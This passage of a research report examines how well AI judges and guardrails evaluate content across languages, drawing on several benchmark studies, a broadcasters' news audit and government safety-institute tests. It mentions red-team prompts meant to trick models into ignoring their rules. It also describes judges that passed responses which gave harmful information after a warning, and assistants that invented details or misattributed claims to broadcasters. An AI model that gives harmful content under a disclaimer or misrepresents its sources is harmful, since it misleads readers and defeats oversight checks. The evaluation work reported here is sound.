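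Longer-lasting research communities have managed harder work. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of native test data of any region in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, thanks to projects such as MasakhaNER, in which dozens of researchers labelled the names of people and places in African-language text. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that such projects produce the data that best reflects local culture, but that each project covers few languages.

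Groups like these already include people who know the language and have experience labelling text, whom MEMERAG and mFAVA had to search for. Paying an existing group for the 25 to 50 hours that a small faithfulness set requires would probably get better results than recruiting strangers online. Speakers could also choose the source texts, so a Hausa test could use Hausa newspapers or health leaflets rather than depend on what the BBC or Wikipedia publishes.

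## What the gap means for checking AI content across cultures

Suppose a health charity in Kenya uses a language model to summarise its leaflets in Kikuyu. None of the human-labelled benchmarks covers Kikuyu, so the charity relies on a judge that did well in English and Hindi. The judge passes 920 of the first 1,000 summaries. That result is equally consistent with two hypothetical cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
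|---|---|---|
| Summaries with unsupported content | 50 | 200 |
| Faulty summaries the judge flags | 40 | 70 |
| Correct summaries it flags by mistake | 40 | 10 |
| Total flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty summaries that reach readers | 10 | 130 |

The charity sees only the total of 80. Without labels from Kikuyu speakers, it can't tell the two cases apart or correct the measured rate.

Researchers take the same risk. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of how researchers validate their judges, examines 33 papers that used a judge on several languages or on a low-resource one. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human labels in at least one language. Eight included no check, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages. In one, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali text, and the researchers justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language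 coverage. A check can also leave out most of a judge's languages, as when one team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

### Whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language

A developer can test a judge without labels in the new language by translating a text whose quality is already known and running the judge on both versions. If the translation is accurate but the verdicts differ, the judge is wrong in one of the languages.

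In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five LLM judges on five tasks in 25 languages. They showed the judges only correct answers, so an ideal judge would have accepted them all. The abstract reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 for agreement across languages, and later papers often repeat that figure. But the published scores average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

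But these low kappas make the judges look more erratic than they were. When nearly all verdicts are "correct", kappa treats most of the agreement as luck, as it did for the 20 sentences in the first section. One can work backwards from kappa to the raw agreement:

agreement = expected + kappa × (1 − expected)

GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a passage, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.977² + 0.023², or about 0.955. With a kappa of 0.14, the actual agreement is about 0.96. The last column below, calculated this way for this report, shows how often a judge gives the same verdict on an item in two randomly chosen languages.

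| Judge | Task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Questions about a passage | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Summaries | 59.8% | 0.23 | 63% |

On summaries, GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, but it changed its verdict about a fifth of the time. GPT-3.5 has one of the lower kappas and hardly ever changed its verdict. That doesn't make GPT-3.5 the better judge, because it may have accepted almost anything, and a test without wrong answers can't detect that.

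Liu and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, fixed this in a November 2026 study by pairing each exam question with one right and one wrong answer. Kappa across 23 languages was 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen3.8-27B. Comparing 0.95 with the earlier 0.3 would exaggerate the progress, because the labels are now balanced and the task is different. Still, GPT-6.1's verdicts hardly changed from one language to another.

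The other two judges, Jev and Qwen, tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes. In the dataset's seven low-resource languages, which include Burmese, Swahili and Yoruba, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were right in English but wrong in the other language, while only 1.4% changed from wrong to right. Most of Jev's new mistakes came from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These made up 8.25% of all its verdicts, compared with 1.03% for GPT-6.1. Qwen's new mistakes came mainly from rejecting correct answers. Jev would therefore make a model's Yoruba answers look better than they are, and Qwen would make them look worse. A developer can't assume in advance whether a judge will be too lenient or too strict in a new language.

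A judge can also be consistent across languages without being accurate. GPT-6.1, which was very consistent on exam questions, reached a balanced accuracy of only 73.5 against MEMERAG's human labels. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a translation test can miss faults that a judge has in every language.

### One pass mark for all languages

Many systems use a score instead of a verdict and publish whatever is above a fixed mark. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Four were prompted judges, and the other four were reward models, which give a text a numerical score and are mostly used to train chatbots.

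The judges' average scores for identical content differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of the web (rank correlation −0.81).

The usual test of evaluators doesn't reveal this because it checks whether they can pick the better of two answers, which they mostly did, often more than 90% of the time. Adding half a point to the score of every Hindi answer leaves their order unchanged but moves many of them over the pass mark. When Zhou and colleagues set a single pass mark so that half of all answers passed, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. It scored the same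 poor answer to a loaded question about free speech −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

Setting a separate pass mark for each language would help, but the system would first have to recognise the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi questions in English text, a language-identification tool labelled 44% of them as English, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain, though uncertainty explained only part of the effect. The study's scores measure general quality and safety, so faithfulness scores might shift less or more. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic also have far more text than Kikuyu, and the study does not show how evaluators would score a language with so little text.

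### The judge matters more than the prompt

Developers often try to make a judge more reliable by rewording its instructions. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared nine ways of prompting four open models in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African ones. They collected over a million scores, most for texts written by people and the rest for machine translations.

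For summaries, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 6%. The effect of a prompt also depended on the judge. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop was in Yoruba, at 2.16 points. The judges agreed somewhat on which prompts produced higher scores for translations into well-resourced languages (a rank correlation of 0.46), but hardly at all for low-resource languages (0.04).

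Liu and colleagues found that Jev was almost as accurate with translated instructions (89.2%) as with English ones (89.4%). English instructions are therefore a reasonable starting point, but a prompt that works with one judge needs retesting with another.

Mehrabi and colleagues treat human-written summaries as good ones, but most of theirs come from XL-Sum, which uses the openings of BBC articles as summaries. These often contain details missing from the rest of the article, so a judge that marks them down for unsupported content may be right. Mehrabi and colleagues don't address this possibility. With the plainest prompt, Gemma gave the summaries an average of only 3.15. It was also the strictest judge of answers and mathematics, though, so it was more likely strict in general than responding to unsupported details. The comparison with human ratings can't settle the question, because it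 covers translations in several languages but summaries only in English.

### Faithful answers that still mislead

A judge that made no mistakes in any language would still check only one of three things that can go wrong.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a checker called Glider that assessed a chatbot's answer against rules written in Farsi. Glider flagged the answer for misrepresenting "Qadiran" as a "Mujtahid". This was a clear faithfulness error by the checker, because neither word was in the answer.

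An answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong or harmful if the source is poor or was written for someone else. Suppose an Iranian who has fled political persecution asks a chatbot for help, and it accurately repeats a government page advising travellers in difficulty to contact their embassy. Contacting the embassy could expose this person to arrest or deportation, yet the answer would get full marks on a faithfulness benchmark. So would an answer that repeats a mistranslated date from a small Wikipedia edition.

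Summaries in different languages can differ in emphasis even when they are all accurate. The article about Marrow Ferry reported that the council would close the bridge for repairs in May. A summary in one language might read "The council will repair the bridge in May", and in another "The council will close the bridge in May". The article supports both, but readers would learn of an improvement from the first and a disruption from the second.

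Some labels partly cover this last category. MEMERAG's annotators count a change in certainty as an error, and SEAHORSE includes a rating for whether a summary captures the main ideas. But in both, annotators judge one text at a time, and someone has to read the two versions side by side to notice that each leaves out what the other puts first.

Readers who can't or don't check the original are the most likely to be misled. Khanum and Bashir (2026) note that South Asian scholars increasingly use AI summaries to sift through Urdu newspapers from 1947 onwards, and study how the software distorts the newspapers' content. A historian who uses summaries to choose which articles to open won't see what the summaries of the other articles left out.

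### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is the largest multilingual audit of AI products in use. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages.

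The EBU-BBC audit found at least one significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 AI assistant answers. Reuters' *Leading AI assistants misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses* (2025) reports that 81% had a problem of some kind. The most common serious problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes attributing an incorrect claim to a broadcaster. Gemini raised this average considerably, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other assistants. Another 2025 summary of the audit, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, reports major accuracy errors in 20% of answers, including invented details and outdated information.

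These categories include both faithfulness and factuality errors. An assistant that attributes to the BBC something it never reported has misrepresented its source, but one that accurately repeats last year's article about who holds an office has been faithful to an outdated source. The 45% therefore measures how often a reader gets a seriously flawed answer about the news, and isn't comparable with the error rates of faithfulness benchmarks.

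The EBU (2025) concluded that the problem isn't tied to language, market or assistant. The audit does show serious faults throughout, but not that they are equally common. Different journalists rated each language, and native speakers' standards can differ widely, as mFACE's Bengali and Japanese ratings show. The later test of chatbots on current news found accuracy about ten points lower for Hindi than for most other regions.

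The assistants were also improving. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the rate of significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's February 2025 study to 37% in the comparable part of this one. The models behind all four products have changed since then. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show whether the decline has continued.

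### The safety institutes' joint tests

Government AI safety institutes have run a series of joint tests. An overview by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, describes the first as a trial of Llama 3.1 405B that included SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about supplied passages. That is the closest the series has come to testing faithfulness. The second tested safety, but it is more useful here because people checked the judge in every language.

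*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then staff at the institutes did the same, usually with only a few reviewers per language.

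On average, human reviewers rated 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and English responses usually scored slightly higher. The judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese.

| Language | Judge and reviewers disagree |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

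One would not expect this order from the amount of text available in each language, since Japanese has vastly more than Kiswahili. The test partly explains it, because the judge did worst on the trick prompts and the Cantonese set had none. Strict reviewers would also produce more disagreement than lenient ones, whatever the judge did. Even so, a developer who used the amount of text in a language to predict where the judge would fail would have been wrong about Japanese.

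The judge typically erred by accepting responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. When asked about testing a named person's hair for DNA, a model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test requires. The judge rated this response acceptable, but the human reviewer did not. Phrases such as "according to the article" might mislead a faithfulness judge in the same way, though the exercise didn't test that.

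Some responses could not be checked this way at all. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, one model replied with incomprehensible Telugu and then an English paragraph about the actress Reese Witherspoon living in Reykjavik. Benchmarks that accept only fluent answers, as Mu-SHROOM did, leave out this kind of failure.

The reviewers also noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness in those cultures. A reader could mistake an indirect refusal for permission.

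### Pakzad's tests in English and Farsi

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (2026), by Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai, reports a smaller test focused on people seeking asylum. They wrote 30 questions in English, on subjects such as appeals and sending money from Iran, and used the same 30 in Farsi. Three models answered the questions. Three guardrails, which check a chatbot's answers against a written policy, each scored the answers twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. One of the authors, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee issues, also rated all the answers.

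The table gives average scores from 1 to 5 for a guardrail called FlowJudge.

| Answers by | Language | Human | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4o | English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| Mistral Small | English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
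| Mistral Small | Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The human rater found the Farsi answers worse than the English ones for all three models, but with the English policy, FlowJudge scored the Farsi answers higher for two of them. A charity relying on FlowJudge would have concluded that Mistral Small served Farsi speakers better than English speakers. This disagreement fits the pattern Zhou and colleagues describe.

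Glider was much stricter and less stable. Changing only the language of the policy moved its score by at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for 36% to 53% of answers. FlowJudge's score moved that much in at most 3.3% of cases, but mainly because it gave nearly everything high marks. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or fail, changed its verdict on 10% to 21% of answers.

These results come from one rater and 30 questions, and only GPT-5-nano ran more than once, so some of Glider's changes may be random. Another limitation is that the test is about safety and usefulness, though one result is relevant to factual checking. The models gave conflicting deadlines for an asylum appeal in Italy, around 15 or 30 days, and FlowJudge praised answers as factual even though it couldn't look the deadline up.

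Pakzad's essay *Don't Trust the Salt* (2026) discusses summaries and gives an example of "bilingual shadow reasoning", in which small changes to a model's policy later affect decisions. A summary altered this way could contain only supported statements and still lead its reader to a different conclusion. The example shows that this can happen, but one example can't show how often.

### What AI companies report by language

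Uppadhyay and colleagues found that many releases include no multilingual results, so someone choosing a model or a judge for Farsi may find little help in the developer's own documents. Published safety research is a poor substitute. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field centres on English and that the gap with other languages is growing.

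Even when a company publishes results by language, they may be for a different task. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from 2025, covers models that classify content according to a policy the developer supplies, much as Pakzad's guardrails do. Its multilingual results come from an exam professionally translated into 14 languages, which OpenAI notes doesn't directly assess classification with a policy. So a developer can learn how well a model answers exam questions in Arabic, for example, but not how often it misclassifies Arabic content.

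An exam score in a system card, the document that companies publish with a new model, has the same limit when used as evidence of faithfulness. A useful result in the 2026 cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would come from a task in which the model has a source. It would give a figure for each language, since an average over 14 languages can hide a failure in one. If a judge did the scoring, the card would also need to report how often that judge agreed with speakers of each language.

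### The case that the gap is closing

Most of the alarming figures come from old models. On the exam questions, GPT-6.1 judged 97.3% of English answers correctly, 96.8% of Welsh ones and 93.1% of Yoruba ones. Yoruba was its worst language, so its accuracy never fell nearly as far as Jev's, which dropped to 74.9%. This is an improvement for anyone who can pay for the better judge, but GPT-6.1 still made about two and a half times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English.

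METAL provides better evidence on transfer. It is a set of summaries in ten languages, and three people labelled each summary for hallucinations. Liu and colleagues tested how well their three judges assessed faithfulness on 968 of these summaries, including some in Swahili. The figures are balanced accuracy.

| Language | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6 | 75.2 | 76.9 |
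| Japanese | 90.7 | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Swahili | 87.4 | 90.2 | 81.2 |
| Bengali | 79.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| Hindi | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Average of all ten | 85.9 | 84.9 | 79.2 |

All three judges did better in Swahili than in English. With fewer than 100 summaries per language, each score could easily be off by eight points, and the English items may be harder. But the judges scored between 81 and 90 in Swahili, which is too high for judges that performed poorly in the language. The SEAHORSE metric also kept its accuracy across mFACE's 45 languages. Together, these results are good evidence that the ability to compare a text with its source can carry over to languages with few labels.

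The gap in exam scores doesn't carry over predictably to checking AI content. All three judges did worst in Hindi on METAL, while Jev and GPT-6.1 did best in Hindi on MEMERAG. GPT-6.1, the most expensive and most consistent of the three, has the lowest average on METAL. Exam scores would not have predicted either result, yet they are all a developer working in Kikuyu has to go on.

Newer methods may help. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) describes a way to train a judge to reconsider its reasoning so that its verdicts match across languages. The training improved both accuracy and consistency in models from several families. Taking a vote among a judge's verdicts in different languages was less reliable, and on two tests it was worse than using the judge unchanged.

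A judge that gives a confidence score also lets a developer send doubtful cases to a person. When Jev's confidence about an exam answer was at least 95%, it was right 99.2% of the time, but this left 72% of the answers for people to check. These figures pool all 23 languages. That share would probably be larger in Yoruba, where reviewers are harder to find.

Using a better judge doesn't settle whose standards apply. For the Cantonese part of the safety institutes' test, the translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong. The reviewers worked in Canada and applied the law and customs that Hong Kong immigrants live under there, and some prompts about wrongdoing no longer made sense as tests. Although readers in Hong Kong and Hong Kong immigrants in Canada read the same language, a developer has to choose which group's standards to use before a person or a model can label the answers.
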